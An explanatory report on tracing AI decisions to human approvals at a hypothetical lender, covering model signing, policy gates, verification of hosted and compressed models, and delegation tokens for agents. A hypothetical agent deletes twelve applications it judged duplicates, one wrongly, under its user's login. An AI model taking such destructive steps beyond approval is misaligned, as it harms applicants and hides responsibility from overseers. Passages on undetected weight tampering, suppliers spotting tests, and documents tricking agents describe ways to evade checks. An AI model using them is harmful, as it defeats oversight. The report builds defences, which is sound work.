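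An automatic signature shows which training job produced a model, but it doesn't show that anyone looked at the model. According to Google's white paper, the company's signed records link a model to a service account, which represents an application rather than a human user. A publisher's signature shows who the model comes from. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue, and in an experiment with the model-sharing site Kaggle, OpenSSF linked each signature to the author's identity. Users can then tell that a model comes from NVIDIA or from that author, but not whether anyone considered it fit for deciding on loans.

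The lender therefore needs a separate attestation from its model approver, signed with her own key and referring to the hash of the signed list. The training job's signature still shows her which job produced the files she is approving, but it is weaker evidence about the training data. Google's white paper notes that training is long, resource-intensive and hard to isolate, so it is difficult to guarantee a complete record of what went into a model. It adds that people currently have to trust whoever ran the tests, and suggests running them in protected hardware that reports tamper-proof scores.

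### Refusing an unsigned model

A signature can block an unapproved model only if software checks it and acts on the result. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents the Model Validation Operator, which does this. Kubernetes is a system for running containers on many machines, and it starts them in groups called pods. When someone creates a pod with a certain label, the operator adds a small program that has to finish first. This program verifies the model's signature and checks that the signer matches the identity named in the policy. If either check fails, the pod does not start.

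The operator ignores pods without the label, so an engineer could bypass the check by forgetting one line. Adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. The lender would need another rule that rejects any loan-system pod without the label. The operator also checks the model only at startup, so it would not detect later changes.

Sigstore described the tool as an alpha version, and in August 2026 Red Hat still offered its edition as a "Tech Preview" (*RHSA 2026:50911*, 2026). In *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, Red Hat engineers Ayushi and Sharma (2026) say that organisations sign and verify containers but "almost never" AI models. They also mention trouble with models that have been compressed or merged with an adapter, a small set of additional weights. These changes produce new files, so the old signature no longer matches. The check should fail in this case,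 because the compressed model may decide some applications differently and nobody has approved it yet.

### Writing the policy as code

A signature check alone cannot enforce a rule such as "two people must have approved this". The gate also needs a policy that software can evaluate. The payments company Block uses such a policy for containers, as its *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* explains. Block's gate verifies the signature, then checks the signed details, such as the repository, branch and build system, against written rules. In Block's tests, the gate rejects a container that has no signature, one signed with the key of a different build system from the one expected, and one whose signature is valid but whose details name the wrong build system.

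If the services that Block's gate depends on don't respond within ten seconds, the gate normally refuses the container. To save time, the gate stores results for up to an hour. A lender that did the same might accept an approval for up to an hour after the approver had withdrawn it.

The lender's policy could look like this in plain words:

```
Service:   online loan decisions
Approvals: data approver           - every dataset used in training
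           model approver          - this model hash
           configuration approver  - this prompt hash
           deployment approver     - this model hash with this prompt hash
People:    four different humans; nobody approves a change
           they wrote or asked an agent to write
Test:      passed with this model hash and this prompt hash,
           before the deployment approval
Scope:     model, configuration and deployment approvals must
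           cover every loan type in the release
Expiry:    these three approvals lapse after 90 days
Otherwise: issue no credentials
Override:  24 hours, with a written reason; notify compliance
```

The case reviewer is not included because she decides on individual applications after the system has started. The deployment approval has to name both the model hash and the configuration hash because the model approver and the configuration approver each reviewed only their own part.

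The table compares the release that affected the electrician with a second release, in which the lender has replaced the new line with an instruction to send unverified incomes to a loan officer. The hashes are again shortened to four characters.

| Check | 3 June: model M7, prompt 12 | 1 July: model M7, prompt 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Data approval | 3 Feb, dataset D4 | 3 Feb, dataset D4 |
| Model approval | 24 March, hash 5be0 | Renewed 26 June, hash 5be0 |
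| Configuration approval | 12 May, hash c27d | 25 June, hash 81fa |
| Test of this pair | **Missing**: M7 tested only with prompt 11 | 29 June, passed |
| Deployment approval | 2 June, 5be0 with c27d | 30 June, 5be0 with 81fa |
| Scope | **Too narrow**: release covers all online loans, prompt 12 approved for personal loans only | All online loans |
| Expiry | All three approvals valid | All three approvals valid |
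| Result | No credentials | Credentials issued |

This policy rejects the June release because of the missing test and the narrow scope. A gate that checked only for consent would have accepted it, since all four approvers had signed. The policy would also have rejected the July release if the model approver had not renewed her approval, which lapsed on 22 June.

The required test would have helped the electrician only if it had included people like her. If every test case is someone with a regular salary, M7 passes with the harmful prompt 12, and the gate admits the prompt once someone has widened the scope. The lender could add the hash of the test cases to the policy, so that a named person has to approve them and nobody can quietly remove the difficult ones. A person still has to judge whether the cases are good enough.

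If the gate checks approvals only when the system starts, they can expire while it is running. A daily check like Google's would alert the owners, but they would still have to act. Stopping the system automatically is safer for applicants only if loan officers are available to take over.

Lees and Chuvakin recommend starting such a policy in a mode that reports violations without blocking anything. Google began this way, but its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually runs only a short trial to check that the rules are correct, then enforces them.

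### What the gate can check and who runs it

The lender's gate can verify who signed each approval, how many people signed, whether the test came before the deployment approval, and whether the test and approvals all refer to the exact files about to run. Even the count of signers depends on an accurate list of who holds each key, because the gate would count one engineer with two keys under different names as two people.

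SLSA says it does not address two trusted people who collude, a harmful change that looks harmless, or a reviewer who approves a change without looking at it. An organisation can ask for more reviewers, or more senior ones, but SLSA warns of diminishing returns.

The people who administer the gate can undo all its checks. In one of SLSA's examples, an administrator removes the review requirement, adds a change and then restores the requirement to hide what happened. Google's rule that policy changes need a review makes this harder. Lees and Chuvakin also advise keeping the policy, the list of accepted signers and the attestations in separate projects, so that different people can control them. At the lender, the compliance office could keep the list of approvers while the technical team runs the gate, and any change to the policy could require approval from one person in each group. None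 of the four approvers should be able to edit the policy or the list alone.

The lender also has to trust the company that hosts its code, whose staff may be able to bypass every rule the lender has set. SLSA suggests asking the company roughly how many people have this access and whether a second person must approve what they do with it.

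## How can anyone tell that the approved model is the one that ran?

The lender's model approver signed for one file, M7 with the hash 5be0, after reading its test results. The gate can confirm that this file is on the server when the loan system starts. That doesn't prove the file produced the electrician's refusal, because a running system can differ from what people approved.

### How a running system can differ from the approved one

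Companies often compress a model before they use it so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Quantization does this by rounding each weight, usually stored as a 16-bit number, to fewer bits, often about four. If an engineer at the lender compresses M7, the gate rejects the result like any other unapproved file. But if the supplier compresses the base model before delivery, the lender may never see the original that the supplier tested.

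Many companies send requests to a model on a supplier's servers and select it by name, so their own gate has no model file to check. The supplier can retrain the model, compress it, replace it with a smaller imitation or change its system prompt without changing the name, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 hosted endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. When asked about these, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

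The input differs each time, even when the model and prompt are fixed. For every application, the loan system combines the prompt, the applicant's details, documents it retrieves, results from its tools, and any notes it keeps from earlier conversations. If a colleague edits the lender's income policy on 16 June, the system may retrieve the new version for the electrician on 17 June. The hashes of M7 and prompt 12 stay the same, but none of the four approvers has seen the text the model received.

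### Can an outsider verify a compressed model?

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that offer models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. Two contained no model weights. For the other 198, they asked whether a third party could compress the original model again, using only what the publisher had recorded, and get exactly the same bytes. This requires the original weights, the compression program and its version, the calibration data (statistics showing which weights matter most), and the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the compression program).

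None of the 198 repositories records the build environment, so an outsider cannot verify any of them by this test. For 148 repositories, the standard file data lacked only the build environment and the program version, and 19 of the 198 model cards name the program's release. The count of 148 is generous because it treats a public base model as the source even when the repository holds a retrained version. Only 111 repositories meet the stricter rule of including a full-precision file themselves.

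The zero comes partly from the format, since GGUF has no field for the build environment. It measures record-keeping and does not mean that anyone tampered with the models or that nobody could reproduce them. Ordinary software shows that better records are possible. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system come out identical when someone rebuilds them.

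The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. All four belong to one publisher, who discloses more than most. With the information on the model cards, one of the eight files matched. Liu and Tsai then added two settings that the cards omit:

- **The recipe for each part of the model.** The card gives a single label, such as "Q4_K_M", but the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision than the label's standard preset does. The researchers read the actual recipe from the header of the published file.
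- **Floating-point contraction.** A compiler can merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. The tiny difference can change which values the program stores.

With both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors, which are common in PCs and servers. On arm64 processors, the type in recent Apple computers, five matched. Two of the three arm64 failures occurred because the program stores blocks of zeros differently there, although the numbers are the same. The file that never matched came from an older release, which adapts to the processor of the machine that builds it. None of the six configurations the researchers tried reproduced that file.

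An outsider also needs the publisher's own calibration file. Liu and Tsai recomputed a calibration file from the same text and model, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. Compressing the model with the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 parts.

Most of this would be easy to fix. With contraction switched off, both types of processor produced identical files for all four compression types in the main test. In the one model checked, quality fell by 0.06%, which is within the measurement error. As of September 2026, contraction was still not switched off by default in llama.cpp, the program that most of these publishers use or build on.

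Until honest rebuilds of a model match, a mismatch does not prove tampering, so an attacker could hide small changes. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, up to about two million small random edits would be hard to tell from ordinary differences between machines. Targeted edits can have a larger effect with fewer changes. By slightly changing the weights for a single word, the researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the change.

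### Why signing the compressed file is not enough

When a company compresses a model, neither its signature nor the original developer's shows that the compressed file came from the original. The developer's signature covers a different file with a different hash. The company's signature shows who published the compressed file, but the company could sign it just as validly after tampering with the model.

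Liu and Tsai propose that the compressing company sign a list of everything it used, including the hash of the original, the recipe, the calibration file and the build environment. Anyone could then repeat the compression, compare the hashes and publish the result in a public log. Matching hashes would verify only the compression. An attacker can prepare an original that behaves normally until someone compresses it, and the hashes would still match.

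If a lender compresses M7 itself, the simplest solution is to test the compressed file and have the model approver sign for its hash. The approver then needs the link to the original only if she relies on someone else's tests of the original, such as the supplier's safety evaluation.

### Four kinds of evidence about a single output

Even if the right file was approved, someone still has to show that it produced the reply the electrician received. If a supplier hosts the model, the lender can look for four kinds of evidence.

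| Evidence | What it can show | Whom the lender has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request and response | The signer vouches that this reply belongs to this request | The signer, usually the supplier |
| Tests from outside | The service behaves differently from a reference copy or from last month | The reference, and that the supplier treats tests like real requests |
| Trusted hardware | A protected machine loaded software and weights with these hashes | The chip maker and the people who reviewed the server code |
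| Proof of inference | The model the supplier committed to gives this reply to this request | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |

### Signed requests and responses

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes adding a signature to the replies of existing AI services. The lender's software sends an application together with a random number. The supplier's server hashes the request and the reply and signs both hashes together. The lender's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature to detect whether anyone between the two companies altered either text. An intermediary allowed to rewrite requests, for example to add standard instructions, signs a receipt containing the request's hashes before and after the change.

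In 100 runs on a test system, checking took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. The test system used a simulated supplier instead of a real model, so AEX is still a prototype.

Guan states that AEX does not prove which weights ran, or that there were no hidden prompts or retrieved documents. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to signed receipts in general because they come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Signed receipts are still useful in a dispute because the supplier cannot later deny having sent the reply. If the reply included a version name, the signature covers that too.

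### Testing a hosted model from outside

Customers can also test a service without the supplier's help. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method of repeatedly requesting a single token (a word or part of a word) and recording the probabilities the model assigns to the candidates. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something has changed. The method costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an earlier method called Model Equality Testing, but it works only if the service reveals the probabilities. Months of monitoring show that it is ready to use, although the researchers could not confirm what caused each suspected change.

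Finding out whether a service runs a particular model is harder. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a supplier that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to calculate how likely that model would be to write each reply. Even honest suppliers differ in their sampling settings, default prompts and server software, usually without documenting them, and these differences can look like cheating in a simple comparison.

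A dishonest supplier can also recognise the test questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which tests services that pass requests on to other companies' models, warns that such a service may send the tests to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. The lender could reduce this risk by using realistic loan applications as tests. But if the tests showed that 5% of replies came from another model, they still wouldn't show whether the reply about the electrician was one of them.

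### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the memory, detects tampering and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. This signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. GPUs do most of the computing for a large model, and NVIDIA's newer ones offer the same protection.

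The measurement identifies the server software, and *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how to extend it to secret weights. The server's code is public, so an outsider can read it and check that the hardware measured that code. The server hashes the weights when it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The outsider can rely on the hash without seeing the weights because she knows what the code does. If the same server also signs each reply, as Guan suggests, the evidence links a single refusal to a particular set of weights.

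This is the most mature of the stronger methods. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for most language model queries on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, and lists Apple's Private Cloud Compute as already in production. The hardware has known weaknesses, including attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The bigger obstacle for the lender is that it needs the supplier's cooperation to switch the protection on or to check it.

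A buyer should also ask which machine a report covers. Phala's *Anthropic*, a product page for access to Claude Opus 5, lists a receipt number and an attestation report for the gateway. A gateway report alone identifies the software that passes the request along, but not the model weights used to answer it.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses trusted hardware to record a model's history. Data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment each run in a protected environment. At the end of each stage, the software signs a record containing the hashes of all the stage's inputs and outputs, and the hash of the previous stage's record. At the lender, these records would show that M7 came from dataset D4, even if a cloud company's staff had access to the training machines. They would not show which model gave a particular reply.

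Atlas relies on the hardware, the log's operator and whoever checks the records, and it does not address side-channel or physical attacks. In preliminary tests, it slowed training by less than 8%. Spoczynski and colleagues tried their prototype on BERT, a small older language model, and on a model that sorts search results. GPU support was still incomplete.

### Proofs of inference

With a proof of inference, the lender doesn't have to trust the supplier or a chip maker. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each reply, the supplier can then prove that the committed model produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a system of this kind whose proofs keep the weights secret.

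*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. One high-end GPU processes about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes roughly nine seconds. The proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. This is too much for every chatbot reply, but a lender might accept it for the few refusals that applicants dispute.

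FlashProve is a prototype. Its team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Song raises a more basic problem. Full proofs of this kind cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, but the version that serves customers uses floating-point numbers and rounds differently. The two can give different replies when the text is long or two words are almost equally likely, and an honest supplier then cannot produce a proof. As with compression, the lender would have to ask which version its model approver tested.

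A proof also does not show when the computation took place. Song notes that a proof in a design of this type shows that the supplier has a valid computation, but not which machine did what. Suppose a cheaper model refused the electrician, and M7, the approved model, would have refused her too. The supplier could run M7 afterwards and deliver a valid proof. This hardly matters for her complaint, because M7 reaches the same decision.

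Researchers are trying to make proofs faster, usually by giving up some other property. *Sable* (2026) needs roughly 15 to 25 milliseconds per token for a model with 32 billion weights, but its proofs do not hide the weights, so it suits models that are already public. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's own protocol commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network.

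Song's design works with the floating-point version and checks random samples of the computation. At the default setting, a supplier could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth of the work requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

### The smallest record that connects a refusal to an approval

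If the lender runs M7 on its own servers, it does not need a proof of inference to trace the electrician's refusal. It needs one short record per decision, which the server writes when it sends the reply:

```
Application:    no. 4471, 17 June, 10:42
Input hash:     e08d  (everything the model read)
Output hash:    77b1  (the refusal and its one-line reason)
Model hash:     5be0  (computed from the weights in use)
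Prompt hash:    c27d
Approval:       b6e4  (the deployment approval in the audit trail)
Signature:      the loan server's key
```

An investigator looks up the application, checks the signature and follows the reference b6e4 to the deployment approval of 2 June. That approval lists the model 5be0 and the prompt c27d, and she compares both with the hashes in the record. If they match, she can use the audit trail to find the other approvals and the people who gave them. The record needs the two hashes as well as the reference because the reference alone would be only a claim that the server was running an approved release.

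The server has to compute the model hash itself from the weights it loads. This can be slow for a large model, and *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports times of up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor for a model with only 1.6 billion weights. Sentry's own software checks the weights on the GPU as they load, up to 269 times faster than the ordinary-processor program it was compared with. The check shows that the right weights were in memory, and the server's signed record then links them to the reply. If the lender's own administrators might tamper with the server, the lender can run it on trusted hardware.

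The input hash deals with the edited income policy. The lender keeps the full input with the application file, and the hash shows that nobody has changed it since. The case reviewer's confirmation can refer to the output hash to show which text she saw.

Hashing alone does not hide a short text, because anyone can hash "accepted" and "refused" and see which one matches. Guan warns of this and recommends adding a random number to the request. The lender should add one to the input and one to the output before hashing them, and keep both numbers in the application file.

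### If the supplier discloses only a version name

Now suppose the supplier hosts M7 and returns nothing but the name "loan-model-2" with each reply. The lender can still fill in every line of the record except the model hash. It can show which prompt and documents it sent, what came back, and who at the lender approved the prompt and the rollout. It cannot establish:

- whether the weights on 17 June were the ones its model approver had tested in March;
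- whether the supplier had compressed the model or sent this request to a cheaper one;
- whether the supplier added hidden instructions, or reused a stored answer to a similar application;
- who at the supplier approved any of this.

The gap also makes the cause harder to find. If an engineer reruns the application in July with the old prompt and the system now accepts it, the difference may come from the prompt or from an unannounced change to the model. To help tell which, she can also rerun it with prompt 12. If the system still refuses, the prompt is the likelier cause. If it accepts, the model or something else on the supplier's side has probably changed, unless random sampling explains the difference. The lender could also send the same test applications every night, including some with irregular incomes, to find out roughly when the results changed.

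Before signing the contract, the lender can ask the supplier for a hash of each fixed version, notice before any change, and signed replies that include the hash. Without trusted hardware or a proof, the lender has only the supplier's word that the hash matches the model that ran. But the claim is precise enough that an auditor with access to the supplier's servers could later show if it was false.

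## How can an AI agent's actions be tied to a person's permission?

The lender's loan system only accepts or refuses applications. An agent acts through tools, such as by running commands or changing files, and chooses many of its actions as it works. Suppose that on 2 July the lender's complaints manager asks an agent to reopen June's wrong refusals so they can be corrected. The agent runs on her laptop under her login. It reopens 180 applications and deletes twelve others that it takes for duplicates. One of the twelve is a new application from the electrician, with her latest tax return. The loan system logs the deletion as "complaints manager, 14:20".

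### When an agent uses a person's login

An investigator reading this entry cannot tell whether the manager deleted the application herself, told the agent to do it, or knew nothing about it. If she deleted it on purpose, she could blame the agent, and nothing in the log would disprove her claim.

NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes giving agents personal or company credentials as a common pattern. An agent running under a person's local account can impersonate that person and use all of their access rights. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that people cannot credibly deny what they did.

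Existing login technology partly explains the habit. OAuth 2.0 is the protocol that lets a calendar app read someone's flight bookings without knowing her airline password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a company that uses OAuth unchanged for agents ends up either letting the agent reuse the person's access token or giving it a broad, permanent key. This key doesn't even show which agent acted, because any person or program that obtains it can use it.

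NIST advises giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. The log entry could then read "complaints agent 7, for the complaints manager, under grant G31", and the investigator could look up what G31 allowed.

### Standing permission and approval of a single action

If G31 is a standing permission, the manager agreed in advance to a kind of action, such as deleting duplicates, and the agent decided by itself that the electrician's application was a duplicate. If G31 is an approval of a single action, the agent proposed deleting this application and the manager agreed before the agent deleted it. The log should show which kind of permission G31 is, because under a standing permission the manager may never have seen the application.

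Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a series of individually authorised steps may produce an outcome that nobody had in mind when authorising any of them. For example, an agent with standing permission to read loan files and send letters could write to one applicant and quote another's income.

Asking the manager about every step would close this gap in theory, but she would soon click "allow" without reading. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until they accept one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests using fixed rules for common actions and asking the user about rare or sensitive ones. At the lender, the agent could reopen applications without asking but would need approval for each deletion.

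### How the manager delegates to the agent

South and colleagues extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related protocol for logging in. In their design, the manager would delegate the task like this:

1. She logs in to the lender's identity provider, the service that vouches for who people are. It issues an ID token, a signed statement of her identity.
2. She registers the agent with the same service. The agent receives its own ID token, which contains a unique identifier and can also list its abilities and limitations.
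3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and says what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where others can check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the loan system, which checks them before it grants access.

In plain words, the delegation token might say:

```
Grant:      G31
From:       complaints manager   (ID token, hash 4b7e)
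To:         complaints agent 7   (ID token, hash d2c0)
May:        read applications refused from 3 to 30 June;
            reopen those refused for unverified income
Limit:      250 applications
Ask first:  before deleting or withdrawing anything
Expires:    2 July, 18:00
Withdrawn?  check with the lender's identity provider
Signature:  the complaints manager's key
```

The manager probably asked for this in less detail, perhaps by writing "please fix the wrong refusals from June". South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce on their own, and a malicious document can trick an agent into ignoring them. They propose that a language model translate the request into precise rules about which files and tools the agent may use, and that the user correct and approve those rules. Ordinary software then enforces them, so even a confused agent cannot open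 a file the rules don't allow.

The manager is therefore signing off on the translation, and she has to notice if it permits too much. South and colleagues leave open how reliably models translate such requests. They also concede that precise rules suit files and databases better than open-ended tasks. For example, a rule can stop the agent from opening July's applications, but it is hard to write one that defines which refusals are wrong.

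### Sub-agents and withdrawn permissions

Suppose complaints agent 7 starts a second agent to read the applicants' tax returns. The second agent should receive a narrower grant that lets it read the returns until 16:00 but not reopen anything. When it requests a file, the loan system should be able to follow the chain of grants back to the manager and check that no grant allows more than the one before it.

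Agents can together exceed a limit on quantity even when each stays within its own grant. If agent 7 starts ten agents and allows each to reopen 100 applications, every grant is below the manager's limit of 250, but together they permit 1,000. The loan system therefore has to count all the reopened applications against the manager's original grant.

If the manager sees the deletions at 14:25 and withdraws G31, the grants below it should also stop working. They stop immediately only if the loan system checks for withdrawals at every request. Otherwise the agents can continue until their tokens expire, which is a good reason to issue tokens that last hours rather than months. *AI Identity* describes an alternative in which a vault keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference, which the lender can cancel to withdraw access.

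These checks mostly require careful engineering inside one company, but they are harder across companies. Reece (2026) notes in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing tokens were meant for a single trust domain and a few handovers. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along a longer chain verify which person started it. If the lender's agent hands a task to a credit bureau's agent, the bureau may have to trust the lender's claim that the manager gave permission.

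### What the standards bodies have produced

In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asked companies how to tie agents' actions back to human authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with working examples, but the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. In October NIST also published a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

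The project starts with agents inside companies and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. NIST expects consumer services to be harder, because a shop has little control over its customers' agents and may mistake an agent using a customer's password for the customer.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has several competing drafts. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, applies existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. An IETF working group has since adopted this draft and continues it under the name AIMS. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares AIMS with two independent proposals, both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other has become an input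 to work at the OpenID Foundation.

Other drafts cover parts of the problem. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026) gives each agent an identifier that can never be reassigned, so an old log entry still identifies the right agent, but it doesn't cover agents that act on a user's behalf. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines OAuth extensions for evidence of the user's consent and for longer chains of delegation. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the IETF's San Francisco meeting included a session on tracing delegation between agents. A lender that builds its system now should expect to change the token format later, but it can already give each agent its own identity, a narrow grant and a short expiry.

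### A purchase with signed mandates

*Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* describes a more detailed format for payments, designed because payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy". Google launched the protocol with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. *AP2*, a documentation page from the software vendor Lumar, says that the protocol went to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, in April 2026, and that adoption was still at the early-pilot stage in July.

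The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed permissions. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be closed, meaning it refers to one exact purchase, or open, meaning it only sets conditions.

Suppose the electrician asks a shopping agent for "a good insulation tester for under $400". If she is present, the agent finds one and the shop sends a signed checkout with the item and the price. A trusted screen, whose software must not use a language model, shows her this checkout. She approves this single purchase by signing both closed mandates, which contain the checkout's hash. The shop must reject the order if the hash doesn't match the checkout it created.

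If she can't look at her phone while working, she signs two open mandates beforehand. They contain her conditions and the agent's public key, and the specification recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time. The agent later picks a tester for $389, signs the closed mandates with its own key, and presents them together with hers. She has signed a standing permission, and only the agent has signed for this particular tester.

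| Part of the purchase | Who decided | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| An insulation tester | Electrician, in the open Checkout Mandate | Shop |
| At most $400 | Electrician, in the open Payment Mandate | Credential provider, which releases the payment details |
| This agent may buy it | Electrician, by including its key | Shop and credential provider |
| This model, at $389 | Agent, in the closed mandates | Both can check that it meets her conditions |
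| A "good" one | Agent | Nobody |

The last row follows from the protocol's rule that anyone who defines a new kind of condition must also supply an algorithm for checking it. Software can check a price, a category or a minimum customer rating, but it can't check "good". The agent has to turn the word into something measurable or drop it, and the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If the tester turns out to be useless for her work, the mandates prove that she permitted an insulation tester for up to $400, but not that she approved this one. Who bears the loss depends on the law and the contracts.

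The user has to read the trusted screen carefully, because the agent drafts the mandates that she signs. The specification also allows some parties to rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's credential. In that case, a shop depends on the provider's assurance that she agreed.

The agent must use an open mandate only once, and it must not present another until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But the agent could break these rules, and the specification treats it as a potential attacker. One shop cannot see what the agent has bought at another. The credential provider is better placed to notice a second purchase, because the agent needs the provider for both payments.

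### A signed decision to restart an agent

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, deals with a later moment, when monitoring software has stopped an agent and somebody must decide whether it may continue. The decision goes into an Accountability Proof Block, which has three parts:

- **Evidence from the system:** the time and cause of the stop, a measure of how far the agent's behaviour has drifted, a unique event number, and hashes of the approved starting state and of the agent's actions.
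- **The person's decision:** her name, whether she resumes, refuses or recalibrates, her reasons, and the scope of the decision.
- **Her signature**, which covers both of the other parts.

If monitoring had stopped complaints agent 7 after the first deletion, the manager might have signed "resume, but delete nothing more". Nobody could later remove the condition or attach her decision to a different stop without invalidating the signature. The block covers only restarts, so it would not show who permitted the first deletion.

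Fernandez tested 200 signed blocks against nine attacks each, including altered evidence, forged signatures, a swapped name and late reuse. The software detected all 1,800 attempts. One would expect this result from standard digital signatures and a clock, and Fernandez says the security proofs rest on known cryptographic properties. The tests mainly show that the program applies these methods correctly.

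Another experiment was meant to show that every stop gets resolved. Across 3,812 stops in a simulation, the software recovered by itself in 2,012 cases, and a signed block resolved the other 1,800. But a fixed rule made these decisions, not a person. It compared the drift measure with a threshold and chose "resume" every time. The only registered approver was a test identity called Alice. The experiment shows only that every stop had a record, which the software signed with Alice's key. A lender that adopted the design should keep the manager's key on a separate device where she confirms each signature.

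Fernandez excludes cases where a key is stolen. Fernandez also acknowledges that a block doesn't show whether the signer was entitled to decide, so the lender would have to check the signer's name against its list of approvers. For serious decisions, a variant of the block requires several signatures. In 1,000 tests with a threshold of two signatures, it never counted the same key twice. A valid signature proves what evidence the manager saw, but that evidence could be wrong because it comes from the system whose monitoring has just raised an alarm.

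### Why an approval needs an exact object and an expiry

Suppose the agent had asked the manager before deleting the twelve applications. At 14:00 it proposes to delete eleven duplicates, and the manager looks through them and agrees. At 14:10 the electrician's new application arrives. At 14:20 the agent searches again, finds twelve supposed duplicates, including the electrician's application, and deletes them all. If the manager approved "delete the duplicates", her approval appears to cover the electrician's application, even though it arrived after she agreed.

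Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes rules against this kind of error. An approval covers one exact object and action, ends at a set time and works only once. Koch writes about software, firmware and circuit boards, but the rules also suit the lender's files:

```
Action:     delete 11 applications
List hash:  93ac  (application numbers and full contents)
Policy:     1f6b  (the lender's rules on duplicates)
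Approver:   complaints manager
Valid:      once, until 14:30
```

The list of twelve has a different hash, so the loan system rejects the deletion. It would also reject the deletion if an applicant had added a document to one of the eleven files. But some information may never be added to the files, such as an applicant's phone call to say that she does want two loans. The expiry limits how long an approval can remain valid after such a call. The single-use rule stops the agent from using the approval again if somebody restores the files.

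The expiry can also be too short. In Fernandez's tests, a block expired five minutes after the time in the evidence, so a person would have had that long to read everything and sign. An approver who often runs out of time may start signing without reading. An expiry also cannot replace the single-use rule. When Fernandez submitted one block 1,000 times within the five minutes, the software accepted it every time until he turned on the check for repeated event numbers.

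Koch also distinguishes having evidence from having the authority to act on it. The lender's agent may have a complete list of duplicates, but the list must also reflect the current files and show what the policy requires, such as that both applications concern the same person and the same loan. Even then, the list doesn't authorise a deletion, because each source of evidence can establish only certain things. A software test can show that two files match, but not that a human agreed. A second AI model that checks the list doesn't count as an independent authority either, even if it comes from a different company.

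Just before the deletion, the loan system again checks the list, the policy, the manager's authority and whether anyone has already used the approval. It must run these checks and delete the files in one indivisible step, or a file could change in between. It then records what happened. If the connection fails halfway, the agent should check whether the files are gone before it asks for another approval.

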